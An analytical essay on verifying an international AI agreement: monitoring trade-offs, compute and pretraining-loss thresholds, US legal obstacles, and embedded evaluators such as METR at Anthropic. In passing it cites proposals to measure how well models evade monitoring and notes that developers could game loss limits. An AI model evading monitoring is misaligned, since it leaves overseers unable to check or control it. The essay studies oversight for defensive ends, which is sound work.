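Daley argues that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. In his view, AI worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because AI systems can extract secrets from dull records. For example, a series of reports on total chip use might reveal the timing of a company's experiments. A rival could combine those reports with satellite pictures and data on hiring and power consumption to estimate when the company's next model will be ready. It could also store the reports and analyze them again in a few years with better AI.

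A government that fears spying will restrict what it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home can point to that uncertainty and demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis of the records can reduce some of the uncertainty, but it also makes the records more revealing.

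Daley's historical example is the argument over underground nuclear tests. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large enough cavity. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but science could not settle how much risk to accept.

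A government can stop the cycle by accepting more doubt. The United States did this in 1987, counting on noticing any tests of hidden missiles. A secret AI model might give no such sign before it was finished, and its owner could copy it within minutes, so the doubt would be harder to accept than it was with missiles.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring systems to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and for the inspected country to be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to test how much secret information someone could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other data. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but this falls far short of showing that a complete system could withstand an attack by a state.

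He also wants independent teams to test claims about cheating, with funding disclosed and assumptions agreed beforehand. A panel that both governments trust would see the sensitive methods and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Monitoring would have to work during training, with fast challenges and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

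Joint experiments are probably the best place to start, because they can be done without a working data center or a promise to limit anything. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and these methods later became part of a test-ban treaty. Daley says AI would need much shorter cycles. He expects his remedies to slow the feedback loop rather than break it. That seems right, since a senator who opposes any deal with China can also reject the panel.

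### Is compute a good thing to count?

Compute is useful as a measure because monitors can see it before a model exists. A large training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, all of which leave evidence. But the measure's usefulness depends on a stable relationship between the amount of compute and what the model can do.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 4, 2026) provides the clearest evidence so far that the relationship between training compute and capability is changing. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed recent gains mainly to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said a 10²⁶ threshold could miss quite capable models and that Anthropic has recommended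 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A lower threshold is much harder to police. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, so 3,000 chips could finish it in a little over three months. In a country with a million chips, that is 0.08 percent of a year's computing. The threshold would also have to keep falling. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at T has to be

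T / gᵗ

after t years to catch the same ability. If g is 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ has to drop below 10²⁵ in just over two years.

The day after Kaplan's post, a comment on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that saying "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more, and that it matters how much compute the dangerous abilities need. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements also help large runs more than small ones. A country with few chips would then gain less from a new algorithm than a country with many. These points show that compute still matters, but not that a fixed threshold would work. A finished model can also gain abilities without a new training run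 by using more compute to answer questions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training refines it. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But loss doesn't measure the capabilities added by later training, which can be substantial. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out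 that developers could also game a loss limit by building a capable model that predicts the test text badly.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI. These measures are closer than compute to what governments worry about, but inspectors would need access to the models and to the developer's internal work. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but checking it would reveal much less to a rival, so it is still a useful trigger for declaring a training run.

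### Owners, warrants and the Senate

In the United States, private companies own most of what inspectors would want to see. Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said disclosing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. An agreement based on compute would require every large developer to report its training compute.

Classified work is a bigger problem. Daley notes that the same data center may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military. Washington would probably insist on a national security exclusion, as it did for nuclear safeguards. The exclusion would weaken an AI agreement more, because an excluded data center could carry out the very runs that the agreement requires the country to declare, and China would want the same exclusion. As a compromise, inspectors could count the chips entering and leaving such a building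 without going inside, much as Soviet officers watched the factory gates in Utah. This would limit how much computing each side could hide, though the limit would have to be low to be of much use.

Under the Constitution's limits on searches, data center owners could make the government get a warrant, as chemical plant owners can. An administrative warrant should be enough for routine visits to check chip inventories. A challenge inspection might require evidence of a crime, and a few weeks in court could delay inspectors for a large part of a three-month training run. Congress could reduce the delay by making consent to inspection a condition of operating a large cluster, but companies might challenge that in court too. The condition would be similar to Belfield's idea of tying access to chips to compliance.

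A treaty would need approval from two thirds of the Senate, which could attach conditions as it did to the chemical weapons treaty. An agreement based on an ordinary law would need approval from both houses. Either way, the threshold set in the agreement would have to change faster than Congress usually acts. The agreement could let a joint commission lower it, but senators might object to giving that power to a body in which China had a vote.

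### Evaluators inside American companies

American AI companies have started to give outsiders inside access, though not foreign governments. Anthropic gives a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the team's reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, who would verify safety practices and track measures such as how the company divides its computing power.

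The bills before Congress would require some outside scrutiny. Each of the three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. In July 2026 the original version of the FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but by early December only the SAFE AI Act had support from both parties.

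| Arrangement | Who would examine the models | What could follow | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit staff | Published findings | Under way |
| White House requirement | External auditors whom developers hire | Unclear | Deadline of December 31 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Government could block a model, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
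| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Government could block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but say its biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also be the most useful preparation for a treaty, since it would let the government limit the growth of AI capabilities and the resources that go into them. A treaty would depend on domestic powers of that kind.

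Domestic evaluators can see much more than Daley's agreement requires because companies and the government can hold them accountable. An American evaluator who leaked a model's design could face a lawsuit or prosecution, while the Chinese government would probably welcome the same leak from one of its officials. METR's access to internal documents is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic or the US government would let a Chinese inspector count chips.

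Domestic regulators could still do part of the work by collecting the detailed records and sending the joint secretariat only a short statement that a run had stayed within its declared size. That would protect company secrets well, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator. Inspectors from the secretariat could reduce that reliance by testing some of the statements on randomly chosen chips.
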